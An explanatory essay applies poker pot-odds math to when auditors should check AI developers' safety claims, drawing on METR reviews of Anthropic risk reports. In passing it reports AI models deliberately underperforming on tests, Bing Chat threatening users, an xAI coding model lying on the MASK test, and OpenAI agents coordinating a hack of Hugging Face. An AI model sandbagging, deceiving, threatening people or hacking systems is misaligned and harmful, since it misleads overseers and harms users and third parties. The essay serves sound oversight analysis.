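# Break-even bluff probability as a threshold for auditing AI developers' safety claims

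## How pot odds set a break-even probability for calling a bet

In poker, the break-even bluff probability is the chance that an opponent is bluffing at which calling (paying to see the opponent's cards) and folding (giving up the hand) have the same expected value, or average result over many repetitions. Players calculate it from the money already on the table and the price of calling. When a single bet remains, it is always below one half, so a player can profit from calling a bet that is probably honest. Regulators and independent auditors face a similar choice when an artificial intelligence (AI) developer says a model is safe and outsiders cannot check the claim for themselves. They can accept the claim or spend time and money investigating it. How useful the poker calculation is to them depends on whether the conditions it relies on in poker also hold for safety claims.

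### One bet left

In Texas hold 'em, the most familiar form of poker, each player holds two private cards and shares five face-up cards with everyone else. The best five-card hand wins. Over several rounds, players stake chips that form the pot, which goes to the winner. A player bets by putting more chips into the pot. The opponent can then call, matching the bet so that the two players compare hands (the showdown), or fold, surrendering the pot without a comparison. This section leaves out the third option, raising. A bluff is a bet with a hand that the bettor expects to lose if the opponent calls.

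*Thoughts on Game Theory*, a Card Player magazine column by the professional gambler Steve Zolotow, gives a useful example. The shared cards are the queen, jack and two of spades, the eight of hearts and the seven of diamonds. One player holds the king and four of spades, which makes a king-high flush (five cards of one suit). The other holds the ace of spades and one more card. If that card is a spade, that player has the higher flush and wins. Otherwise, the king-high flush wins. With no more cards to come, the pot holds 100 chips and the player with the ace bets 50.

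Suppose the player with the king has inferred from the earlier betting that the opponent holds the ace, so only the last card is in doubt. A king-high flush is usually a strong hand, but here it beats a bluff and loses to every other hand the opponent would bet. Players call such a hand a "bluff catcher".

The caller can see or infer eight cards, and seven of the remaining 44 are spades. If we ignore what the earlier rounds revealed, the opponent had about a 16% chance of holding the winning card before the bet. The bet raises that estimate considerably because an opponent with a spade will always bet, while one without a spade will often give up. If the opponent bluffs with only three of the 37 losing cards (an illustrative assumption), ten possible cards would lead to a bet, and three of those are bluffs. The caller then estimates a 30% chance of a bluff and a 70% chance of losing if they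 call.

### The threshold, step by step

Let P be the pot before the bet, B the bet, and p the caller's probability that the bet is a bluff. Folding is worth zero from this point on. It does not bring back the chips the caller put in the pot in earlier rounds, so they don't count toward the value of folding.

Calling has two possible results. Against a bluff, the caller collects the pot and the opponent's bet, a gain of P + B. Against a real hand, the caller loses the B chips that the call cost. Weighting each result by its probability gives

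Expected value of calling = p(P + B) − (1 − p)B

which multiplies out to p(P + 2B) − B. Calling and folding are equally good when this equals zero, and that happens at

p = B / (P + 2B)

The player should call above that probability and fold below it. In the hand above, the threshold is 50 / (100 + 100), or 25%, so the player's estimate of 30% justifies a call.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Basic Strategy*, a set of slides from a university course on poker, puts the same result in a form that is easier to remember: the chance of winning must exceed the caller's payment as a share of the pot after the call. Here the caller supplies 50 of a final 200 chips. That explains the 2 in the formula, which newcomers tend to leave out. The final pot contains the bet twice, once from each player. (The ratio without the 2, B / (P + B), is the answer to the bettor's question of how often a pure bluff has to succeed.)

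Pot odds express the same information as a ratio of what the caller stands to win to what they must put in. Calling 50 chips to win 150 gives pot odds of 3 to 1. The table below assumes a pot of 100 chips before the bet. Its percentages match those the tournament player Jonathan Little gives in *Learning The Required Poker Math* for bets of the same size relative to the pot.

| Bet | Gain if the bet is a bluff | Loss if it is not | Pot odds | Break-even probability |
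|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (a tenth of the pot) | 110 | 10 | 11 to 1 | 8.3% |
| 50 (half the pot) | 150 | 50 | 3 to 1 | 25% |
| 100 (the pot) | 200 | 100 | 2 to 1 | 33.3% |
| 200 (twice the pot) | 300 | 200 | 1.5 to 1 | 40% |
| 300 (three times the pot) | 400 | 300 | 1.33 to 1 | 42.9% |

The values in the last column rise more and more slowly. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by B gives a threshold of 1 / (2 + P/B), which shows why. As the bet grows, P/B shrinks towards zero and the threshold approaches one half, but it stays below one half as long as there are chips in the pot. If the pot were empty, the caller would risk B to win B and would need to be right half the time to break even. Chips already in the pot add to what the caller can win, so they lower the threshold.

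Suppose a player calls the half-pot bet 100 times and the opponent is bluffing in 30 of those hands. The caller wins 150 chips in each of the 30, or 4,500 in all, and loses 50 chips in each of the other 70, or 3,500. That leaves a profit of 1,000 chips, or ten per hand. With 25 bluffs, the gains and losses are both 3,750 and the caller breaks even. With 20, the caller wins 3,000, loses 4,000 and would have done better to fold every time. The profitable caller and the unprofitable one both lose most of their showdowns, so they would look much alike to someone who counted only wins and losses.

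A player who knows their probability of winning can use the same calculation to find the largest bet worth calling. In the MIT slides' example, a player with two cards to come has a 34% chance of completing a flush, the pot is $380, and the opponent is betting everything. The break-even bet is $404, so the player should call smaller bets and fold to larger ones. A player whose chance is 50% or better can call a bet of any size.

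To use this threshold, the caller doesn't need to know why the opponent bets as often as they do. The threshold depends only on P and B, and p is the probability the caller assigns after seeing the bet. How often good players bluff and call when each anticipates the other is a separate question with a different answer.

### Safety claims, safety cases and audits

In the AI version, the developer makes the bet. A safety claim is a developer's statement that a model, safeguard or practice keeps risk below some level. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) consists largely of numbered claims of this kind. One is that its models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". Another is that the expected harm from known misalignment, meaning behaviour the developer did not intend, is low. Some claims have supporting claims beneath them, so readers can follow the company's reasoning from its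 evidence to its overall assessment.

A document of this kind is close to what engineers call a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the first formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, and note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both written them into their safety frameworks. They criticize how AI developers have used safety cases so far. In aviation, they argue, an engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and testing is just one step. AI developers have tended to argue that a finished model is safe to release because they found nothing wrong with it. The paper also warns of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a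 decision. A safety case gives outsiders more to examine than a bare assurance, but it is still a developer's argument about its own product.

Much of the evidence behind a developer's safety claim is not public. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) accept that many such details are legitimately confidential and conclude that public transparency cannot settle whether a safety claim is true. Checking the claim requires an audit, which is an examination by an outside party with access to non-public information.

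Several kinds of organisation do this work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, now has a team with what Anthropic describes as "employee-like access" to the company. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Government bodies test models too. Brundage and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. The field is young, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of its science and its independence from the companies.

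In this setting, calling means auditing a developer's safety claim, and folding means accepting the claim and letting the developer carry on. A bluff is a safety claim that the developer knows is false or unsupported.

Two reviews by METR illustrate what a call looks like. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument about the catastrophic risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. METR objected to the reasoning and to the use of a staff survey, criticizing the survey's sample size and framing. It wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026): "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This finding concerns the strength of the argument, and the conclusion could still be true. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published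 in November, covered the August report. Anthropic had shared a private version of the report and a large amount of other non-public data. This time METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A poker player can call a bet without anyone's permission, but an auditor generally needs permission to check an AI developer's claims. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers that grant access to non-public information usually do so through individual contracts, and can substantially influence the audit's timing, scope and publication.

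### What has to be true for the formula to work

The formula B / (P + 2B) is exact in poker because of four features of the game. An auditor who wants to use it has to check whether each one also holds for the audit.

A caller can see both the bet, which is exactly what the call costs, and the pot they could win. The Poker TDA (2026), an association that maintains a common set of tournament rules, requires players to keep their chips visible and countable for this reason. Even in poker, the price is only this clear at the end of a hand between two players. Little warns that when others have yet to act, a caller usually needs to win far more often than the pot odds suggest, because someone may raise and force a fold after the caller has paid. Earlier in a hand, the opponent may also bet again on the next card.

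The showdown always happens and always gives the right answer. Under the Poker TDA rules, "cards speak", meaning the cards decide the winner regardless of what a player says about them. When a player has bet everything and the betting is over, the remaining players turn their hands face up. Otherwise, a caller who has kept their own cards can insist on seeing the hand of a player who bet in the last round, which the rules describe as "the hand they paid to see". The formula has no term for calls that fail to reveal a bluff or that make a real hand look like one.

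The player who risks chips on a call also collects the winnings if the call succeeds. In the half-pot example, the caller risks 50 chips to gain 150. If the house took most of the winnings and left the caller a gain of only 10, the caller would break even only if 83% of the bets were bluffs. Nearly every call that had been worth making would no longer be worthwhile, even though the pot and the bet were the same size as before.

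Finally, the cards come from a shuffled deck. The bettor chooses whether to bet but not which cards to hold, so the caller can start from seven winning cards out of 44 and adjust. If the bettor could swap the last card before betting, that count would be useless, and the caller would have to estimate how much the bettor would have to give up to make a swap and how often they would do it.

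## False, mistaken and uncheckable safety claims, and how likely they are

The caller in the poker hand could start from seven winning cards out of 44 and adjust. An auditor also needs a starting figure for p, the probability that a safety claim is false, but has no comparable count to base it on. Safety claims can also go wrong in more ways than a poker bet can, and several don't involve lying.

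### Four kinds of bad claim

A knowing falsehood is the closest match to a bluff. The best-known industrial example is Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. The equivalent for an AI developer would be reporting a clean result from a test it never ran. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* lists disputed commitments at OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, none of which is a proven lie.

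An honest error is a false claim that its maker believes. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself. A cybersecurity blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), adds that the company had not noticed the gap earlier and retroactively changed a risk rating for the worse. Anyone at Anthropic who said during those eleven months that the classifiers covered all use would have been wrong without knowing it. In May 2026, METR found a much smaller error in Anthropic's summary of a staff survey, which had counted one missing answer as a "no".

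An overstatement goes further than its evidence. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, says this is common and suggests comparing what a developer claims with what its tests measured. In the public version of its August 2026 report, for example, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Anthropic was less sure in the private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." The public sentence gave the company's best guess and left out the doubt. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported the firmer version to investors the same day.

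Some claims are too vague to be true or false. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that under OpenAI's own safety framework this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. In the introduction to the model's safety report, OpenAI said it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it conceded that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards were meant only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was clear. If OpenAI is right that its rule has two readings, a claim to have followed it can be true on one and false on the other, and even an auditor with complete access to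 the company could not settle the matter. It makes sense to ask for a clearer claim before paying for an audit.

### Why p includes mistakes

A model that helps someone make a weapon does the same damage whether its developer lied about the safeguards or misunderstood them. Similarly, a poker player who bets in good faith after misreading a club as a spade loses to the king-high flush just as a bluffer does, and the caller gains the same 150 chips.

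The auditor's p should therefore cover both lies and sincere mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that an auditor sees a 3% chance that a developer is lying and a 7% chance that it is sincerely wrong, so p is 10%. An auditor who counted only lies would use 3% and skip every audit with a break-even probability between 3% and 10%, even though these audits are worth doing.

Overstatements are harder to classify. A claim with weak support can still be true, so poor evidence is a reason to raise p but does not make the claim false. Brinsa reports that METR used figures from Anthropic's private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally correct at 1.97, but METR's suggested wording, "roughly two", would have been more informative to a regulator who wanted to know whether the company was close to doubling its pace. The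 auditor has to decide which statement p refers to before estimating p.

Intent matters again once the auditor has found a false claim. A fine for lying can deter someone who is considering lying, but it does nothing about a mistake that nobody has noticed. Liability for mistakes can, however, persuade a company to check its work more carefully. In the United States, new state laws have created more records that could expose both lies and mistakes. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, warn companies that anyone can now compare their compliance documents with what they tell investors and customers, and that discrepancies invite lawsuits and regulatory action. The penalties may still be too small to deter companies. Gallagher points out that California's SB 53, which requires leading developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, caps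 fines at $1 million per violation. OpenAI's valuation at the time was $730 billion.

Intent also affects how much an auditor should trust the developer's other claims. A proven lie casts doubt on everything the same people have said, while a mistake casts doubt mainly on claims that rest on the same data or procedure, such as other statements about which conversations the classifiers screened.

### What "unverifiable" can mean

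People use "unverifiable" for claims that outsiders cannot check from public information, claims that an auditor with access could check at some cost, and claims that nobody can check with any existing method. These three kinds of claim need to be separated because the break-even calculation works only for claims that an auditor with access can settle.

Members of the public who read a risk report cannot see unreleased models, internal test scores or what staff say in interviews. They are therefore badly placed to check the report's safety claims, but someone else may be able to check them.

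METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what access can do. It estimated how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, which outsiders could not do well because the newest models were internal. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for more than eleven weeks. It drew on around fifteen interviews and internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI, and concluded that capabilities on well-specified tasks were probably improving at about twice the earlier rate. This estimate was uncertain but much better than anything the public could have produced.

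More access would not help auditors check some claims. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a developer who calls a model safe because it failed a set of dangerous-capability tests has to assume that the testers thought of every way the model could cause harm, that failure on a simplified test task means failure on the real one, and that the testers drew out the model's full abilities, which is difficult if the model deliberately underperforms. They think a developer might be able to justify these assumptions when the worry is misuse by people, since testers can compare their own skill with that of likely attackers. They see no current way to justify the assumptions when the worry is that a model acts harmfully on its own. Predictions about future models are even harder to justify, because they depend on warning signs appearing well before the dangerous ability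 does, and there is no method for predicting the size of that gap or whether it exists.

Brundage and colleagues describe a similar limit on what auditors can establish. They define four levels of assurance, and auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. In January 2026 they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible. An auditor can therefore test many individual claims but cannot rule out that a determined developer has hidden something.

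The break-even calculation is useful when a safety claim can be checked but checking it takes resources. In the half-pot example, the caller puts in 50 chips for a chance to win 150. If someone burned the bettor's cards before the showdown and nobody could award the pot, calling would lose 50 chips whether the chance of a bluff was 5% or 95%, so there would be no break-even probability. An auditor who investigates a claim that no method can check likewise uses resources and learns nothing, however suspicious they were. At the other extreme, anyone can check a claim that comes with all its data and code, and doing so takes almost no resources. B is then close to zero, and so is the threshold, B / (P + 2B).

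A regulator still has to decide what to do about claims that nobody can check. Barnett and Thiergart would make the developer list its assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and would halt development if the justifications were inadequate. Under that rule, the regulator weighs the harm of allowing an unsafe system against the harm of stopping a safe one, and cannot use an audit to find out whether the system is safe.

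Real claims often combine parts that an auditor can check with parts that nobody can. For example, METR could measure how fast benchmark scores were rising, but it could not establish how far those gains carry over to open-ended work. An auditor can separate the parts of such a claim and apply the break-even calculation to those that can be checked.

### How much outsiders can check

*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026), a small study, provides the best direct measure of what the public can verify. It examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers to see whether a reader could validate each one using only the information released with it. It scored every claim on a six-field rubric for reproducibility. Only 21% of the claims, or about 13, were directly verifiable. The most common problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack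 of access to the developer's test setting.

Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept. Even if the 61 claims were a random draw from everything developers publish, a sample this small would be consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 13% to 33%. The rubric is Chaudhury's own, and a stricter or looser one would change the result. The claims concern performance and reliability as well as safety.

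Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, a larger study, found a similar pattern for safety claims in particular. It rated the support for 412 claims on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards (the information sheets that accompany models on the sharing site Hugging Face) and 24 reports from HELM, a benchmarking project. Overall, 38.1% of the claims had good support and 20.1% had none. Among safety claims, 26.3% had good support and 28.1% had none.

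Using the other 79% in Chaudhury's study as an estimate of p would be a serious mistake, because the studies counted claims that readers could not confirm, and many of those claims may be true. For example, a developer may have run a test well but described it badly. The figures indicate how often reading public documents will fail to settle a question, and so how often an auditor will have to choose between accepting a claim and auditing it.

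The same caution applies to promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023, based on their publicly disclosed behaviour. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83%. On the promise to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may have had poor security, while others may have had good security but not disclosed it, as many security teams would advise.

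### What happened when someone checked

An auditor would ideally base p on a long list of similar claims that somebody had investigated, and on how many of them were false. No such list exists for AI developers. The nearest thing is the few reviews METR has done of Anthropic's reports.

The result of an audit depends heavily on which claim the auditor counts. METR's May review faulted the evidence in Anthropic's February report but accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected that conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but that other evidence since the model's release had persuaded it. This included METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. In November, METR also found that the August report had understated how much AI was speeding up research.

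If the claim is that catastrophic risk was low, METR accepted it both times. If the claim is that the report proved its case, it failed in May. If the claim is that the company was still short of its early warning threshold, METR had real doubts in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a firmer view from Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that the company had crossed the threshold. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

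Some of the difference in the November finding between the company's "not yet" and METR's "about twice" could reflect three months of further acceleration, because the August report covered models up to mid-July, while METR's separate assessment described the pace of progress in October. The two numbers also measure different things, since one is the effect of AI on research speed and the other is the rate at which models improve. METR's estimate was also loose, and METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The 1.97 is better evidence that the public wording was too reassuring, because METR calculated it from the August report's own private figures, which avoids the problem of dates.

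Two accepted conclusions are weak evidence about how often such conclusions are false. An auditor who made no mistakes would find two sound ones in a row a quarter of the time if half of all such conclusions were false, and about 90% of the time if only 5% were. The reviews are therefore evidence for the lower rate, but they cannot rule out the higher one.

The checks varied in depth, too. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written in March, drew on an unredacted copy and other materials and found the evidence "generally clearly represented". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. A reviewer who reads only the developer's account can find gaps in the reasoning, but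 a fault like the classifier gap would not appear in that account until the company noticed it.

Broken commitments are a second kind of evidence, because a developer that has broken a promise cannot truthfully claim to be keeping it. Gallagher cites xAI, which published a rule in August 2025 against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. Google had promised new safety evaluations when an update materially improved performance. In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further evaluations. When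 Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro a week afterwards, Gallagher inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If that is right, the spokesperson's first answer was false, though the spokesperson may not have known it.

These cases can't supply an average p, but they can help an auditor decide which claims deserve a higher one. Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities." Under that policy, admitting that a model had crossed certain thresholds would have forced a commercially painful slowdown. Karnofsky does not believe the pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements, but it is still a reason to be more suspicious of a claim that a model falls just short of a threshold that would trigger such a slowdown than of a claim with no consequences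 for the developer. Anthropic removed some of that pressure in February 2026 by dropping its commitment to pause, which made the policy easier to follow but less useful as a safeguard.

### Which claims get checked

The available record on AI safety claims is a poor guide to how often developers bluff, because companies largely control what enters it. A poker player would have a similar problem if they saw only the hands an opponent chose to show after everyone folded. Most of METR's published reviews concern Anthropic because Anthropic invited them. A company that expects to do badly can decline a review, which keeps its claims out of the record. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the public learns about AI risks mainly from AI companies.

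Campaign groups have the opposite selection bias. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which looks for violations of safety policies and has no reason to list the promises that companies kept. Its cases therefore show what can go wrong, but not how often.

Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of 100 claims come from developers that welcome auditors, and four of those are false. The other 20 come from developers that do not, and six of those are false. The true rate of false claims is 10%. Auditors who see only the first group will find a rate of 5%. A watchdog that picks out the eight most suspicious claims and shows that six are false will find 75%. Neither has made an error, but the average of their results, 40%, is also far from the true rate.

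Selection also happens within a single company. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) recall that Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, and that Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. They also argue that researchers study what is easy to measure and that a good record can mislead. The Challenger space shuttle disaster in 1986 came after nine successful launches. Similarly, a developer's record of true claims about weak models does not show that its claims about a much stronger model will be true.

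There is some evidence against the most cynical view. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was impressed that the August report revealed alarming facts that the company did not have to disclose, assuming Anthropic had not silently left out the worst. Auditors also have their own incentives. METR acknowledged that it might lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions, as Bot Mutiny notes. It also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

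### When a developer says no

A refusal to offer proof might itself be informative. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made the classic argument for this in 1981, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and *Good News and Bad News* respectively. Suppose there are ten sellers, whose goods range in quality from 1 to 10. Each can prove its quality for free, and none can fake the proof. If nobody offers proof, buyers assume the average, 5.5, so every seller rated 6 or higher gains by proving its quality. The silent sellers now average 3, so those rated 4 and 5 prove their quality as well. The seller rated 3 follows, and then the seller rated 2. Only the worst seller has nothing to gain from proof, so buyers can safely infer that a silent seller has the lowest quality.

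For AI developers, quality corresponds to the margin of safety and proof corresponds to an audit. A developer with a sound claim should welcome a cheap audit because it would distinguish that developer from those with something to hide. On this argument, a developer that refuses an audit should expect the auditor to assume the worst.

The argument assumes that sellers lose nothing by offering proof, but an audit burdens an AI developer even when the auditor charges nothing. Suppose each seller in the example gives up two points of value by offering proof. The sellers rated 8, 9 and 10 still offer it, followed by 7 and then 6. The seller rated 5 stays silent, because offering proof would leave that seller with 3, which is no better than the average of the silent group. Five sellers now stay silent, and a buyer who assumes that each has the lowest rating will be wrong about four of them.

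An audit can expose training methods to people who might later work for a competitor, and each extra person with access is another possible route for a thief. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) note in *Don't Trust the Process* that companies commonly cite trade secrets, privacy and security when they limit access, and that the same limits make it easier to misrepresent how good a system is. Honest and dishonest developers can both give this explanation, so it doesn't help an outsider tell them apart.

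METR's November assessment shows how hard the two can be to separate. Anthropic let METR see a great deal but had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measurements and details about what might slow progress down. The company said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Brinsa reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say where redactions mattered, but wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

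Evidence that a company has found ways to improve its models faster is valuable to competitors, and it is also evidence of the risk that METR was investigating. Both an honest company and one trying to play down the danger would want to hide it, so an outsider can learn very little from the redactions alone about which kind of company this is. The pattern across reviews fits a commercial motive reasonably well. Anthropic made no redactions to the October review of misalignment, which contained less that a competitor could use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, found no redacted information that was important to its conclusions beyond what it noted in the text.

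Redaction is also a milder step than refusal, because the auditor has seen the evidence even if the public has not. Anthropic came closer to a refusal when it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety work. Bot Mutiny reports that this happened midway through the assessment, before METR had reached any conclusion about the division, so the company is less likely to have been reacting to a bad result. Because the check was dropped, nobody outside Anthropic has verified how the computing power was divided.

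Bayes' rule shows how much a refusal should change an auditor's estimate of p, the probability that a claim is false. Suppose 100 developers make similar claims. Five know their claim is false, five are mistaken, and 90 are right, so p starts at 10%. The auditor offers all of them an inexpensive audit. Of those who are lying, 80% refuse. Of the rest, 20% refuse because of trade secrets or security. The mistaken developers refuse at the same rate as those who are right because they believe their own claims.

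| Claim | All developers | Refuse | Agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be false | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| False by mistake | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| True | 90 | 18 | 72 |
| Total | 100 | 23 | 77 |

Five of the 23 developers who refused had made a false claim, so p rises from 10% to about 22% after a refusal. The auditor should be more than twice as suspicious, but the other 18 developers were telling the truth.

The result depends heavily on how often honest developers refuse. If 5% did, p after a refusal would be about 49%. If 60% did, it would be about 11%, and auditors would learn almost nothing from a refusal. Auditors can lower this rate. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material on the company's premises under strict confidentiality, or using AI tools to summarise it. Each measure removes an honest reason to refuse, so the remaining refusals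 are more suspicious. Mowshowitz instead wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

However, a refusal is not evidence of an honest mistake. After a refusal, the auditor's estimate of the probability that the developer is lying rises from 5% to 17%, while the estimated probability that it is mistaken falls slightly, from 5% to 4%. Among the 77 developers who agree to an audit, five still make false claims, and four of those claims are honest mistakes. An auditor who investigated only the developers that refused would therefore miss most of the honest mistakes.

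## What an audit costs and saves, compared with a poker call

An auditor who has estimated p, the probability that a safety claim is false, must then decide whether p is high enough to justify an audit. That depends on what the audit would cost and how much harm it could prevent. The calculation is simplest for a hypothetical audit that is always correct.

### The break-even point for a perfect audit

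Let K be the full cost of one audit, including any delay and security risk. Let V be the expected loss averted when an auditor catches a false claim and someone acts on the finding. Accepting the claim corresponds to folding, so it counts as zero. An audit costs K whatever it finds, and it saves V if the claim is false, so

Expected value of auditing = pV − K

This equals zero at

p = K / V

Suppose an audit costs 1 unit (K) and catching a false claim saves 100 (V). The threshold is then 1%. If an auditor checks 100 claims, each with a 3% chance of being false, the audits cost 100 units and catch three false claims on average, which saves 300. The net saving is 200 units, even though an average of 97 audits find nothing wrong.

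The formula differs from the poker threshold, B / (P + 2B), because a caller who wins gets the bet back. In the half-pot example, the winning caller gains 150 chips and recovers the 50 they bet. An auditor who catches a false claim has still used up weeks of expert time, so the net gain is V − K. Copying the poker formula, with K as the bet and V as the winnings, would give K / (V + K). That is 0.99% here, close enough to the correct 1%, but when K is 50 it gives 33% instead of the correct 50%.

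Unlike the threshold for a poker call, the audit threshold can also exceed 50%. A poker bettor stakes as many chips as the caller, so a successful call always gains at least as much as a failed one loses. An audit's cost and benefit are not linked in this way. If K is 80, the threshold is 80%. If K is more than 100, the audit is not worth doing even when the claim is certainly false.

These figures cover only two options, auditing the claim and accepting it. A regulator may also have the power to block a system without an audit, which makes sense when the claim is almost certainly false. Suppose F, the loss from blocking a system whose safety claim was true, is 20 units. Blocking without an audit then loses (1 − p) × 20 units on average. When p is above 95%, that is less than the 1 unit an audit costs. With these numbers, an audit is the best choice when p is between 1% and 95%.

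Higher stakes raise the caller's threshold but lower the auditor's. With 100 chips already in the pot, doubling a bet from 50 to 100 raises the caller's threshold from 25% to 33%. Doubling V from 100 to 200 halves the auditor's threshold from 1% to 0.5%. The difference arises because a bigger bet increases both what the caller can win and what they must pay, whereas a more dangerous model increases the harm an audit could prevent without necessarily making the audit more expensive. A poker player can therefore sometimes scare off a caller by betting more, but a developer that makes a safety claim about a more dangerous system gives the auditor a stronger reason to check it.

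### What an audit costs

The auditor's fee is the easiest part of K to estimate. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a limited audit, lasting a few weeks to a few months, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. They expect a deeper audit over several months to cost $1 million or more, and one with continuous access to cost several million dollars a year. They call these loose estimates with very high uncertainty. If one unit in the example stands for $1 million, a K of 1 matches their figure for the deeper audit, and a V of 100 means an averted loss of $100 million.

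Computing can cost as much as people. In August 2026, two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined how OpenAI's agents had coordinated a hack of the model-sharing site Hugging Face over several days, and published the results as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the inquiry used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill for their models, and that OpenAI paid for them. The computing alone therefore cost as much as Brundage and colleagues expect an entire limited audit to cost.

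Staff costs can also be roughly estimated. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, reports that AVERI, a think tank founded by Miles Brundage, wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff and two years of operations, or about $460,000 per person per year. AVERI does not conduct audits, but it needs people with similar expertise. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half staff for more than eleven weeks, or slightly over half a year of one person's time. At AVERI's rate, that work would cost about $250,000, excluding computing.

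The developer's staff also spend time on interviews, documents and technical support, and the auditor's bill may not include that time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by leading developers, gives their view in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It describes the time and computing needed to repeat a developer's tests in full as a real cost, and notes that few experts both understand a particular danger and know how to draw out a model's full abilities.

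Delay can be the largest cost, but only if the release has to wait for the audit. METR's review of Anthropic's February report, for example, came out when the model was already in use, so it did not delay the release.

When a release does have to wait, the developer's lost revenue is a poor measure of what society loses. Suppose a one-month delay costs a developer $100 million in sales, and its customers spend $80 million of that on a competitor's model. The $80 million has moved from one company to another. Society loses whatever extra benefit the newer model would have given those customers, plus the value of the work that nobody did because of the delay, less the cost of the computing that work would have needed. The total might be $20 million, or more than $100 million if the model would have sped up medical research, since future patients would have benefited without paying the developer.

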